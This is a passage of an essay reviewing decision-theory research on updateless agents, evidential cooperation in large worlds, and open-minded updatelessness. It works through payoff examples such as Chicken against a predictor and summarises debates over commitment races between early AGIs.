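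Kollin thinks this leads both agents to defect. Each agent imagines that she is the ideal agent and that her opponent is an approximator. She knows that the opponent also imagines being ideal, and so takes itself to be in a game between two ideal agents, where cooperation is the right choice. She therefore expects it to cooperate whatever she does, so she defects. The opponent reasons the same way. Kollin isn't sure how to formalise this, or whether the agents would really affect each other or only pretend to.

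Even ideal UCDT agents may struggle to cooperate if the game is asymmetric, as most real games are, since two players rarely get exactly the same utility from each outcome. The players are then in different situations and look up different entries in the table, so it isn't obvious that one agent's choice determines the other's. A possible fix is for each agent to be updateless about which player it is. Each adopts the policy "cooperate if I am player 1, and cooperate if I am player 2", and since both choose from the same position, each agent's choice determines the policy of both. Kollin expects asymmetry to cause extra trouble for approximators under either theory. The agents could also be updateless about which of them has more computing power, but the one with more might then have to leave some of it unused.

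Kollin concludes only that UEDT is preferable to UCDT, all else being equal, if you want your updateless theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents. He assumes, rather than argues, that a reasonable theory should recommend such cooperation. UEDT agents may still get it wrong. For example, one with little computing power might ignore correlations because they are hard to compute, and so behave much like a UCDT agent.

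### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Which theory is right matters more if the universe is very large. Hardly anyone meets a near-copy of herself in ordinary life, but a large enough universe, or a collection of many universes, probably contains agents who reason much as we do, though we can never affect or hear from them. If we benefit their values, this is evidence that they will benefit ours. Oesterheld (2017) introduced this idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

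Oesterheld gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little of it is left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a flourishing society worth 100 units to distant agents who care about other things too. Elsewhere, an agent who mainly values art lives in a world full of both art and suffering, and could easily relieve the suffering. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will too.

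He shows why the number of players matters with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people choose without communicating. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. If all cooperate they get $38 each, and if all defect they get $5 each. Suppose that if one player cooperates, the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates rises by *d*. She gives up $5 and expects to gain $38*d*, so cooperating pays if *d* is above about 0.13. With a million other players, *d* would need to be only 0.0000025. In a large world, a very weak correlation can therefore be enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

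But there has to be some correlation with agents whose values differ from one's own, and Kollin's argument about approximations makes this a problem. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, cites the argument as his reason for doubting that ECL gives any guidance to real agents who try to follow FDT. Such agents can be sure of making the same decision only if they are exact copies, and exact copies have the same values, so they have nothing to trade. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a list of objections and replies, acknowledges that Kollin's argument may leave FDT's supporters in need of a new theory if they want this kind of cooperation.

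Kollin wrote that document's section on noncausal decision theories. He doesn't appear to have published his own post on ECL, and his views on it come from comments. He describes ECL as correlation plus caring about what happens where the other agent lives. An agent who didn't care about this would gain nothing from a distant stranger's help.

He also distinguishes ECL from trade between agents who are updateless about their own values. Such an agent chooses as if she didn't yet know what she would value. If her prior gave her even odds of valuing art or happiness, she might adopt a policy of promoting both, even after finding that she cares only about happiness. Kollin thinks ECL needs weaker assumptions. This seems right, because an agent who takes part in ECL can act entirely on the values she has. She helps the art lovers only because helping them is evidence that they will promote happiness.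 Neither kind requires the agents to simulate each other and make conditional offers, which is what people usually mean by "acausal trade".

Kollin adds that one should expect more twins who share one's values than twins with opposed values. This could determine whether ECL matters in practice.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) gives a toy model in which the chooser's values gain more if she cooperates, mainly because of agents who don't share them. There are a million agents, 10,000 of whom share the chooser's values. Each agent can either take $1 for their own values or have $3 split equally among all million agents. The chooser's decision raises the probability that another agent does the same by 0.002 if that agent shares her values, and by 0.001 if not. Defecting brings her values about $21, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who also defect. Cooperating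 brings them about $30, of which $29.70 comes from agents with different values.

Cooperating would still be the better choice if both kinds of influence were half as strong, because the result depends on the ratio between them, which is two to one here. With the other numbers unchanged, defecting becomes the better choice at a ratio of about three to one. At ten to one, cooperating yields less than $7, while defecting yields $21. Nguyen and Aldred concede that the true ratio is highly contested, though Nguyen thinks it favours cooperation.

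DiGiovanni (2025) takes the opposite view in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He therefore doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks this probably applies to advanced superintelligences too.

Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a 2023 piece he no longer fully endorses, gives a reason to expect such a pattern. If two agents' decisions are linked, the link probably comes from a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which will have shaped their values too. Alice's decisions after lunch are more likely to match her decisions before lunch than those of a random alien who accepts the same decision theory. Buhler thinks even the two Alices might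 decide differently, because a change of mood can alter what she concludes.

ECL's supporters reply that successful reasoners tend to converge, whatever they care about. For this reply to work, they would have to converge on the very specific question of whether to help strangers they will never meet, and nobody has good evidence either way. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL, ECL is not currently one of the group's research priorities.

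Distant agents will also have different options, so it's unclear what would count as making the same choice. Finnveden deals with this in *Asymmetric ECL* by defining actions broadly enough to include deciding to use a certain procedure. Agents who can't do the same physical thing can still both decide to be more inclined to help other value systems. They don't need to help each other directly, since A can help B while B helps C and C helps A. But they need some idea of how to weigh all these values. Treutlein (2023) models this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of each other's values and circumstances.

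All of these arguments assume that there is a correct answer to how strongly two agents correlate, but Martín Soto argues that there may not be one. To judge a correlation, an agent has to estimate what others would do if she chose each of her options, but she takes only one, so she can't check the other estimates. Suppose Alice decides against a cooperative commitment because she predicts that Bob would respond badly, while Bob predicts that he would have reciprocated. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested, and they could keep missing such opportunities forever without either being proved wrong.

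Soto is fairly optimistic that very capable agents would judge these things in similar ways, and puts the chance that superintelligences trying only to coordinate would fail for this reason at about 20%. The worry seems more serious for ECL than for twins in neighbouring rooms, because the twins can find out afterwards what the other did, while someone who cooperates with distant civilisations will never learn whether any of them cooperated back.

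## Updateless commitments by agents who have not thought of everything

Following the policy that was best by one's prior is good advice only if the prior leaves out nothing important, and real agents rarely think of everything. For example, a player might discover a rule halfway through a board game that would have changed her whole strategy. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Kollin, Macé and Clifton, examines whether an updateless agent in that position should stick to the policy she chose in ignorance or switch to the one she would have chosen if she had known what to consider.

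The three authors worry about early artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first AI systems with roughly human breadth of ability. Such a system might commit to demanding 60% of the gains from a deal because it assumes that anyone would prefer 40% to nothing. If its counterpart thinks unequal splits are unfair and has committed to refusing them, both get nothing. A system that had never conceived of this attitude to fairness would have given it no probability.

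In a commitment race, an agent that thinks longer before committing risks letting another agent commit first. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver wins if she is the first to visibly throw her steering wheel out of the window, so each driver has a reason to commit before she has thought carefully. Being known to be updateless gives an agent a similar advantage, so early AGIs might rush to become updateless while there is still a lot they haven't thought of.

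### Awareness growth and Bayesian updating

Becoming aware of a new possibility is different from learning whether a familiar one is true. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone who is unsure of her friend Jan's politics. She thinks Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. If she learns that Jan isn't a conservative, then under Bayesian conditionalization she rescales the other two probabilities to 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist.

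Now suppose she learns nothing about Jan but acquires the concept of a leftist. Her three old probabilities already add up to 1, so conditionalization has nothing to rescale and would leave "leftist" at zero forever. She needs new probabilities over a list that includes "leftist".

Macé, Clifton and Kollin say that an agent has open-minded priors if, whenever her awareness grows, she adopts the prior she now thinks she should have had at the outset. They compare three ways of being updateless:

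- **Closed-minded updatelessness.** The agent ignores the new possibility and carries on with her policy.
- **Ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU).** She revises her prior to cover the new possibility, then follows the policy that was best at the outset by that revised prior. She can only choose among policies that fit what she has already done.
- **Unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU).** She does the same, unless this would let an adversary profit from having made her aware. In that case she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before.

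Closed-mindedness doesn't always determine what to do. If the rule our board game player discovers makes her planned move illegal, she can't follow her plan. The authors don't think this is a serious problem, since she could be open-minded in such cases or follow the nearest legal plan.

### Chicken against a predictor

In the authors' main example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first but foresees perfectly how she will respond. Her payoffs are:

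| | Predictor dares | Predictor swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | −10 | 0 |
| Alice swerves | −1 | between −1 and 0 |

Once the predictor has dared, Alice does better to swerve, so a predictor that foresees her swerving will dare. But if her policy is to dare whatever happens, a normal predictor foresees that daring would lead to a crash, so it swerves, which gives Alice her best outcome. So if all predictors are normal, she should always dare.

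There may also be "crazy" predictors, which dare no matter what. They needn't be irrational. One might have unusual preferences, or have made a commitment on grounds of fairness. If Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy is *p*, her two serious options are these:

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
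| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better if *p* is above 1/10. At *p* = 1/2, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1. At *p* = 1/20, daring is worth −0.5, so she should dare.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve, but it dares. She then realizes that some predictors might always dare. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway.

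An EA-OMU Alice asks what probability *p* she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset. If she divides her probability equally between the two types, *p* is 1/2 and she swerves. The paper calls this unrealistic and suggests that she might instead think about the evolutionary processes that shape how her counterparts reason. If that leads her to set *p* at 1/20, she dares, even though she is certain to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved, so this one must be crazy. An agent who updated on the predictor's move would swerve at any value of *p*. EA-OMU is therefore still a demanding form of updatelessness, since it lets Alice add a possibility to her prior but not update that prior on what the predictor does.

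### Optimality or protection from exploitation

A normal predictor facing the Alice who settles on 1/2 can foresee that, if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and then swerve. So it dares in order to make her think of them, and she gets −1. If she had been certain to ignore the idea, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

An agent is exploitable in this sense if an adversary's best move is to make her aware of something, and she then does worse against that adversary than she would have done with her old policy. At *p* = 1/2, Alice can't be both unexploitable and ex-ante optimal, meaning optimal by the prior she now thinks she should have started with. Under EA-OMU she should swerve, which is optimal but exploitable. Under UE-OMU she should dare, which makes her unexploitable but is four points worse in expectation. The same conflict can arise whenever changing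 policy leaves an agent worse off against the adversary who provokes the change but better off in expectation across all the opponents she might have faced.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin choose EA-OMU because they think UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. The payoffs support their view. By swerving, Alice loses one point against a normal predictor but avoids losing nine against a crazy one, and the expected value of −1 already includes the loss from being exploited. To prefer daring when the two predictors are equally likely, she would have to mind losing one point through exploitation more than losing nine in a crash.

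It is less clear that an EA-OMU agent would want to stay that way. The paper lists three possible reasons why she might make herself closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take more computing power, it may lead her to beliefs or preferences that she now rejects, and others may respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to simulate. A version of the last reason seems to apply to Alice before the game starts. As far as she knows, every predictor is normal. If she suspects that one might dare just to give her ideas, locking in her policy seems to protect her without any downside. So even an agent who starts out open-minded can again feel pressure to commit too early.

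### Whether revisable commitments are worth having

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader called Dagon objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice is nearly sure that she is committing first against a rational opponent, the ability to back out can only hurt her. If she isn't sure, she should have allowed for odd opponents in her probabilities from the start.

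The authors replied that Alice can and should assign some probability to all the specific hypotheses she has thought of being wrong. This might make her more cautious about committing. But it doesn't tell her what to do once she thinks of crazy predictors in particular. She then has to evaluate her policy by either her old prior or a better one, and by the better one she loses nothing in expectation by changing course.

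Ben Levinstein, who supported the approach, wrote that an agent can't really commit her future self to anything, and just does what she would have committed to, given a reconstructed prior. One of the authors agreed and linked this to Meacham's cohesive decision theory, in which the starting prior could be the one the agent would have had if she had been more aware.

Later in the exchange, Dagon made the better point that a "crazy" opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first. If so, *p* depends on how many opponents expect to gain from committing early, and therefore partly on how agents like Alice respond to early commitment.

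### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, argued that open-mindedness lets the race continue in another form. An agent who behaves in a way nobody expected can make others revise their priors to include that behaviour, perhaps giving it a high probability. They then conclude that they should have planned to give in. Agents will therefore race to adopt strange and threatening strategies to shape each other's awareness. He asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitability, where someone learns that you give in to threats and so threatens you.

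Clifton replied that Alice would have wanted to swerve had she been aware of crazy predictors from the beginning, so she is no worse off than a fully aware agent with the same prior. He asked whether Kokotajlo thought she should never swerve, however likely crazy predictors were. Clifton sees the benefit as freeing agents from the choice between committing on a "dumb" prior and exposing themselves to danger by thinking. They can keep thinking, because the right standard is the prior of their fully aware selves. He added that other agents only gain an incentive to make you aware of things you would have wanted to be aware of from the start.

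That last claim is too strong, because an adversary can choose what to mention. Suppose Alice always divides her probability equally between the types she knows of. When she knows only of normal and crazy predictors, *p* is 1/2 and she swerves. If she also knew of nine more types, all of which would swerve if they foresaw her daring, *p* would be 1/11 and she would dare. A normal predictor that makes her aware of crazy predictors but not of the other nine types therefore moves her away from what she would do if fully aware. Clifton compares Alice with someone who has thought of everything, but she usually becomes aware of only some of the possibilities, and sometimes an opponent chooses which ones.

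Still, Kokotajlo's objection doesn't show that closed-mindedness is better. A closed-minded agent is safe from this manipulation, but she drives into every truly crazy predictor. Kokotajlo himself thought it plausible that being updateless about empirical but not logical matters at least eases the problem.

Kokotajlo also doubted that an agent can cleanly separate what she has observed from what she has worked out by reasoning. To reconstruct a prior, she has to remove the effect of the first while keeping the second. Even if she can, agents who refuse to update on observations may still race each other in reasoning, since none of them can work out all the logical consequences of their beliefs at once. The authors replied that nobody knows how to assign priors to logical truths, and that this is a problem for every theory that needs such priors.

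### Where the revised prior comes from

Soto raised what seems to be the most serious objection. The proposal assumes a way to set priors for any state of awareness, and it assumes solutions to the puzzles about logical uncertainty. Soto thought these problems should come first because too much depends on them, and doubted that any of the suggested methods was yet a useful starting point.

The model admittedly takes a theory of priors as an input. The most popular partial answer to what those priors should be is "reverse Bayesianism", the view that when your awareness grows, the ratios between your old probabilities should stay the same. Pettigrew rejects it, partly because of an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to it being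 Bob, so you also give 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. If the ratios stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the possibility that the singer is the other tenant gets probability zero.

Even if reverse Bayesianism were correct, it wouldn't help Alice. She began by assigning probability 1 to a single type of predictor, so she has no ratio between types to preserve, and *p* could be almost anything. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence. Those who think that one's evidence always fixes a single correct set of probabilities are an exception, because they can tell Alice to use that set, provided they can say what it is.

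The theory of priors, which the proposal leaves open, also matters for Kokotajlo's objection because it largely determines how badly awareness growth exposes Alice. If she automatically gives a new idea a probability of 1/2, anyone can defeat her by inventing a strange strategy and acting on it, but she will hold firm against most invented strategies if she gives them very little probability. Clifton later said the original idea was for agents to revise their priors through philosophical reflection as well as in response to new possibilities. That would let Alice correct a bad rule for setting priors, but she would still have to find a better one.

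### The later debate about updatelessness

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024), Soto argues against the hope that advanced AIs will avoid conflict simply by being updateless. An agent does better by letting her actions depend on what she learns, but this also lets others influence her by controlling what she learns. Soto thinks no agent can escape this trade-off completely.

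Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness stops information from harming an agent, because learning something doesn't make her abandon the policy she shares with her counterfactual selves. He didn't recognise it as a refusal to learn or a fear of information. Someone could still punish the agent for learning something, but he thought they would have to make themselves worse off to do so.

The Chicken example is awkward for this view. In it, a normal predictor benefits from giving an open-minded Alice something new to think about, and this harms her. If Alice is closed-minded, she avoids the harm, but only by ignoring a danger that may be real.

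Soto answered that updateless agents with different priors may fail to coordinate. Suppose two Alices meet, each convinced that the other will foresee her policy and give way. Both dare and both get −10, though each followed the best policy according to her own prior. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on compatible beliefs or notions of fairness. Soto shares the intuition that one should do what was best at the outset, but thinks other considerations count against updatelessness.

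Soto treats open-minded updatelessness as a search for partial commitments that look good given what we know now, not as a way out of the trade-off. Clifton partly agrees. If an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded would be harmful, such as others punishing her for it, then stopping can be the right choice under the theory itself. If she knows of none, he thinks it would be arbitrary to assume harm, so she may as well stay open-minded. He has since suggested also considering theories that use counterfactuals but are not updateless.

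*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent is asked to pay repeatedly on a single coin toss. With the earlier payoffs, agreeing to each request has an expected value of $450 under the agent's prior. A strictly updateless agent therefore pays the tenth time as readily as the first, though she has already lost $900 and has known all along that the coin landed heads. Awareness growth gives her no reason to stop, because she had thought of heads from the start. She would need some other reason to revise her prior, and it is hard to see how to allow one without also allowing ordinary updating.

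### Kollin's later work on unawareness

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin and colleagues argue that someone who knows she is missing possibilities should often use a wide range of probabilities, because there is no principled way to decide how likely those possibilities are. In one example, a donor can save a child from malaria, worth 10, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Once she counts uncertain effects on future generations, saving the child is worth anything from −60 to 15 and granting the wish is worth 6, so she can't say which is better. Bracketing lets her set those effects aside and compare 10 with 1. Kollin and colleagues favour "top-down" bracketing, which looks at the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially (2026) instead defends considering people one at a time and leaving out those for whom the comparison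 is unclear.

This approach to probability would change the advice to Alice. If *p* could be anything from 1/20 to 1/2, daring is worth between −0.5 and −5, and swerving is worth −1. Neither is better across the whole range, so she may do either under the paper's standard for imprecise probabilities. The paper also questions resolute choice, because it is unclear why someone who cares about consequences should stick to her original plan when she now ranks another option higher. A similar doubt applies to updatelessness, whether open-minded or closed-minded.
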